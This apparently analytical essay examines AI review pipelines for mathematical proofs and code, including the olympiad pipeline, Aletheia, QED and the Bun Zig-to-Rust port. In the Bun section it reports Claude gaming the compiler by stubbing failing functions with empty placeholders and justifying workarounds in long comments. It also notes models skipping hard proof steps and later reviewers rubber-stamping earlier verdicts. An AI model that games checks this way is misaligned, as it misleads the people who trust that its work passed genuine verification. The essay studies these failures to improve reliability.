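Huang and Yang value step 2, which resembles self-review, mainly for the extra thinking it allows. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call, and it almost always used them all in step 1 without finishing the problem. Some of the improvement at step 2 therefore probably comes from extra compute.

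The reviewer sorts problems into two kinds and must not repair either. A critical error, such as a false calculation, breaks the argument. The reviewer ignores everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, like the other cases in a proof by cases. A justification gap is a step that may be true but needs a better argument. The reviewer notes the gap, assumes the step is true and carries on. One report can therefore cover most of a proof even if an early step is weak.

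If the reviser rejects a criticism, the prompt encourages it to clarify the proof instead. A false alarm then leads to a better explanation of a correct step, which is less risky than replacing the step.

The pipeline accepts a proof only if it passes five reviews. How much this helps depends on how often the reviews make the same mistake. Suppose that 20% of attempts give a valid proof, that valid proofs always pass, and that a flawed proof passes a single review 30% of the time. Under the resampling formula from Stroebl and colleagues, 45% of accepted proofs would be valid after one review and 99% after five independent reviews. If the five reviews always agreed, it would still be 45%. Huang and Yang ran Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 at a low temperature, which makes outputs less random, so repeated reviews may have agreed more than usual.

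The pipeline solved five of the six problems from IMO 2025 with each of three models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The paper gives this as 85.7%, but five out of six is 83.3%. When the evaluation project MathArena had each model write 32 solutions and choose the best itself, Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from review. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure an unspecified number of times per problem to get a correct solution, so the pipeline and the baselines didn't use equal compute. The pipeline's score counts solved problems, while the baseline scores presumably include partial credit or average several attempts, since none of them is a multiple of one-sixth. In the first experiments, Gemini received hints for two problems. It later solved both without hints, but that took more compute.

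In a more convincing, independent test, MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 contestants, while Gemini alone scored 57.7% and would have come 92nd. This is strong evidence that the pipeline as a whole outperforms a single call.

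Huang and Yang call the review loop essential, but they didn't test the pipeline without it or try using the same number of model calls to generate new proofs instead. They also didn't measure the reviewer's accuracy. In their experience, it seldom misses critical errors but sometimes objects to gaps that no mathematician would mind. A reviewer with a different prompt may not perform the same way. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), one 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reviewed proofs with precision between 32% and 77% and recall between 56% and 91%, depending on the prompt.

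### Aletheia and the option of giving up

*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) describes Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent based on Gemini Deep Think. Each review in Aletheia has three possible results. If the reviewer finds the solution correct, the system releases it. If the solution needs minor fixes, a reviser makes them and sends the new version back to the reviewer. If the solution is critically flawed, the generator starts again. Starting again fits the finding by Olausson and colleagues that many repairs of one bad draft rarely help. Aletheia can also search the web, and it can report that it found no solution.

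Luong and Mirrokni compare Aletheia with Deep Think alone at increasing amounts of compute. On the company's internal set of PhD-level exercises, Deep Think reached about 38% at best and Aletheia about 46%. On a set of olympiad problems, Deep Think reached about 90% and Aletheia slightly more. Luong and Mirrokni say Aletheia achieved better reasoning with less compute. If so, extra thinking alone doesn't explain its lead, but web search might. The figures are the company's own and don't include Aletheia without the reviewer.

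*Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account. Two versions of the agent, each with a different base model, worked on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems that mathematicians released in February 2026. As a further check, Gemini 3 Deep Think received each problem and solution, worked out how to approach the problem, and checked the solution line by line. It could rate a solution correct, fixable or wrong, and it rewrote the fixable ones. Nobody changed the solutions by hand.

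The extra check received 13 solutions from the two versions.

| Verdict of the extra check | Solutions | Acceptable to most experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 8 |
| Fixable, then rewritten | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong, so withheld | 1 | not released |

Three of the 12 released solutions were unacceptable, although they had passed both Aletheia's own reviewer and the extra check. One was critically flawed, one was inadequate, and one misinterpreted the problem. The critically flawed proof was one of the two that the extra check had rewritten. The sample is small, but it shows that two model reviews in a row can let serious errors through, even in a system designed for reliability.

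The published result of six problems solved out of ten counts the better of the two versions for each problem. One version solved four problems acceptably and the other solved five, including one whose solution only five of seven experts accepted. Feng and colleagues used their own expertise to choose the preferred version, so human judgement was a final selection stage. Some of the experts who rated the solutions were partly affiliated with Google.

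Aletheia returned no solution to the other four problems. Feng and colleagues expect many mathematicians to prefer no solution to a wrong one, because checking a wrong proof takes up an expert's time. Saving that time matters most when a system works through many problems. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia was applied to 700 open problems from a database of Paul Erdős's conjectures and solved four open questions on its own. By Luong and Mirrokni's classification, none of these four solutions was of publishable quality by itself, although one led to a more general result in a research paper.

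*QED* (2026), an open-source system for proving research-level results, separates the generator from the reviewer because sharing a context had led to circular reasoning. It also makes the generator mark the key original steps of a proof, because models tended to skip the hardest parts and spend their effort on easy ones. With GPT-5.5, its reviewer accepted 17 of 214 proofs, and experts agreed with all 17. This is better than Aletheia's record on FirstProof, though the problems were different. With only 17 cases, the true share of flawed proofs among those accepted could be as high as 16%. The result doesn't show how many of the 197 rejected proofs were valid.

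### Porting Bun to Rust

The best-documented example for code is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the port. All the figures are self-reported, and Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which acquired Bun in December 2025.

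Before the port began, Claude and Sumner wrote a guide for translating common patterns, and Claude prepared a list of how long each piece of data must stay in memory. Reviewers checked both documents. The port then went through several stages, with up to 64 Claude sessions at once.

| Stage | What it receives | What it returns | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | a Zig file and the two guides | a Rust file | code that looks the same but behaves differently |
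| Two reviewers | the change, without the generator's reasoning | reasons why it might fail | missed errors and false alarms |
| Reviser | the change and both reviews | a corrected change | new errors |
| Compiler | the code of one component | a list of errors | it accepts an empty function |
| Test suite | the working program | failed tests | it misses untested behaviour |
| Sumner | test results, reviews and samples of the code | changes to the process, and the decision to merge | nobody can read a million lines closely |

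The reviewers were new Claude sessions told to assume that the code was wrong. Sumner separated the roles on the grounds that a model, like a human author, is biased towards getting its own code accepted. According to one passage, the reviewers saw only the change, but they must also have seen the original Zig code when they checked translated files against it.

Sumner gives an example of an error that only the reviewers caught at that stage, in Rust code that compiled and looked plausible. The code called a library function to close a connection, then immediately freed memory that the library still needed and would later have freed again.

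After Claude had translated all the files and reorganised them into components, the compiler still found about 16,000 errors. When told to get the components to compile, Claude began replacing functions that caused errors with empty placeholders, which the compiler accepts, and writing long comments to justify workarounds. The model reviewers caught these shortcuts, which the deterministic check had encouraged, once Sumner told them to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours.

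Claude next ran the test suite, which contains over a million assertions. The tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run on the Rust version without being translated. The first full run on Bun's build servers had failures in 972 test files. Two days later, 23 files had failures. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms, and he reports that Claude didn't skip or delete any tests.

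Even so, 19 known regressions got past both the reviewers and the tests. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that updated the development server's data was inside a debugging check. Zig always runs such a line, but Rust leaves it out of release builds, so the debug version worked while the released program failed. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, but users may find more.

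The developer Simon Willison (2026) independently checked Sumner's claim that Anthropic was already shipping the port. He found an unreleased Bun version number inside a copy of Claude Code, which supports the claim but doesn't show how well the port works.

Sumner doesn't report how many errors the reviewers found, how many were false alarms, or how many the tests would have caught anyway. Another Claude session made the revisions, so there is no record of how often human authors accepted the reviewers' comments. No one ported the same code without reviewers for comparison. The project cost about $165,000 at standard API prices, but Sumner doesn't split that between writing and review. The port shows that such a pipeline can produce a very large working program, but not whether two reviewers for every change were worth the money.

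### How errors pass between stages

An error can get through several stages because each later stage accepts something an earlier one decided. In FirstProof, one version of Aletheia used an outdated definition of a technical term, and both its reviewer and the extra check passed the solution. The experts who noticed the misreading didn't go on to check the mathematics. A reviewer that accepts the generator's reading of a question can check every step of the proof and still miss this kind of error. To catch it, the reviewer has to decide what the original question means before seeing the answer. Even that precaution isn't reliable, since the extra check's prompt asked for a separate analysis first and the check still passed the solution.

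A stage can also leave a problem for a later stage that never deals with it. During the Bun port, Claude gave a storage setting a temporary value of 64, with a comment saying that a later phase would replace it, but that never happened. The original value was typically 2,048 or more, so the port could store only about 270,000 long filenames instead of 8.4 million, and some real projects reached the limit. A simple deterministic check for comments about unfinished work might have caught this.

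The change also exposed an old error that Claude had copied from the Zig code. A reviewer that only compares a translation with the original will accept such an error, because the two versions match.

Shared notes can spread an error between agents. According to *Turing Agent* (2026), two newer mathematics systems, Danus and Ansatz, store intermediate results that a language model has reviewed but no proof checker has verified. In Danus, several agents work from the same store. If the reviewer accepts a false result, any of them can build a flawed proof on it, and a later reviewer may treat the false result as established.

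A small pilot suggests that later reviews can become useless when they see earlier verdicts. In the paper on reviewers from different models, Song recalls a pipeline in which a worker, a verifier and a director all used the same model. The later stages could see the earlier conclusions and merely agreed with them. Song concludes that limiting what each stage sees matters more than adding stages, but the pilot was a side experiment and Song doesn't rely on it as evidence. The result is consistent with *The Self-Correction Illusion*, in which models stopped challenging outside claims when told to trust them.

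Some stages need earlier results, so a pipeline shouldn't hide them from every stage. A reviser has to see the complaints, and so does the optional step in the olympiad pipeline that checks whether they are correct and removes false alarms. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a similar step in training. But a second reviewer that is supposed to give an independent verdict doesn't need the first one's conclusion.

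Sometimes an independent reviewer checks too little. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts failures into 14 types, three of which concern the end of the process: the system stops too early, checks the result incompletely or not at all, or checks it incorrectly. In one example, a system was asked to write a chess program, and its review stage confirmed that the code compiled but didn't check that the program followed the rules of chess.

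How agents are connected also matters. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) estimates that, relative to a single agent, errors grew 17.2 times when several agents worked without checking one another and 4.4 times when they had a central coordinator. The coordinator can stop some errors before they reach the final answer, but it also assigns the work, so the difference isn't due to review alone. The factors are hard to interpret as ordinary failure rates, because if a single agent failed on just 6% of tasks, 17.2 times that would be over 100%. The ranking of the arrangements is more useful than the exact factors.

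### The order of stages

A common pipeline first runs deterministic checks that take little compute, then has a model review whatever they can't test. After each revision, the pipeline reruns the checks and restores the earlier version if a check that previously passed now fails. The evidence is stronger for some of these choices than for others.

| Choice | Evidence from the studies discussed here |
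|---|---|
| Deterministic checks before model review | practice; no comparison of different orders |
| A new session for the reviewer | tested, with mixed results |
| Hiding earlier verdicts from later reviewers | one small pilot without a controlled comparison |
| Removing false alarms before revision | practice in the olympiad pipeline |
| Several clean reviews before acceptance | practice; no comparison with a single review at equal compute |
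| Restarting after a serious error | indirect support from experiments on repair and fresh attempts |
| Checks after every revision | indirect support from measured break rates |
| Keeping the original if a check newly fails | prevents the breaks that the checks detect |

The main reason to run deterministic checks first is cost. A compiler can reject a faulty program in seconds, which saves paying for a model to read it. But these checks also change the mix of programs the reviewer receives. Suppose that 80 of 100 programs are correct and that tests reject 12 of the 20 wrong ones. The reviewer then receives 80 correct programs and eight wrong ones. If it performs like the invented reviewer in the first section, flagging 60% of wrong programs and 10% of correct ones, it flags about five wrong programs and eight correct ones, and its precision falls from 60% to 38%. Even 38% is optimistic,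 because the errors that pass the tests are probably harder to find, as they seemed to be in the BOBA experiment.

Revising all the flagged programs could therefore lower accuracy. If the reviser fixes half of the wrong programs and breaks half of the correct ones, it fixes 2.4 on average and breaks four. Rerunning the tests would have to catch at least 40% of those breaks to keep accuracy from falling. In the CodeContests experiment by Maimon and colleagues, the example tests would have caught at most about a quarter of the breaks. So when programs have already passed a good test suite, it may be better to use the reviewer's findings to write new tests, or to ask a person, than to revise automatically.

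The Bun port began in the opposite order, with Claude sessions writing and reviewing every file before the program could compile. Compiling came later because the sessions shared working folders, and a slow compiler run could hold up the others. The reviewers could also compare each file with its original straight away. But they may have spent some of their effort on errors the compiler would have found more easily.

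Later, the compiler ran only at the start of each round of fixes. Two sessions then reviewed the fixes and another revised them. If the last revision caused a new compiler error, the compiler didn't catch it until the next round. This is acceptable while a project is still full of errors, as long as the final version goes through every check again. Sumner did this before merging by running the full test suite on all platforms.

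Proofs in ordinary language have no test suite to detect when a revision breaks correct work. The olympiad pipeline sends each revised proof back to the reviewer, but the same model may miss an error it introduced in the revision. Nature reports that many mathematicians now use language models to check their own writing, although the models miss many errors and report some that don't exist. Researchers told the magazine that translating a proof into Lean is safer. The proof checker can then recheck the whole proof after every change, although this verifies the original claim only if the formal statement matches it.

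If a formal version isn't practical, the pipeline can at least save every draft with its reviews, so that a reviewer or a person can compare the revision with the original. The pipeline should present the two versions in both orders and accept the revision only if it wins both times, because Reitich's model often picked whichever answer came first. This rule keeps the original when the reviewer is unsure, but it also rejects some real improvements.
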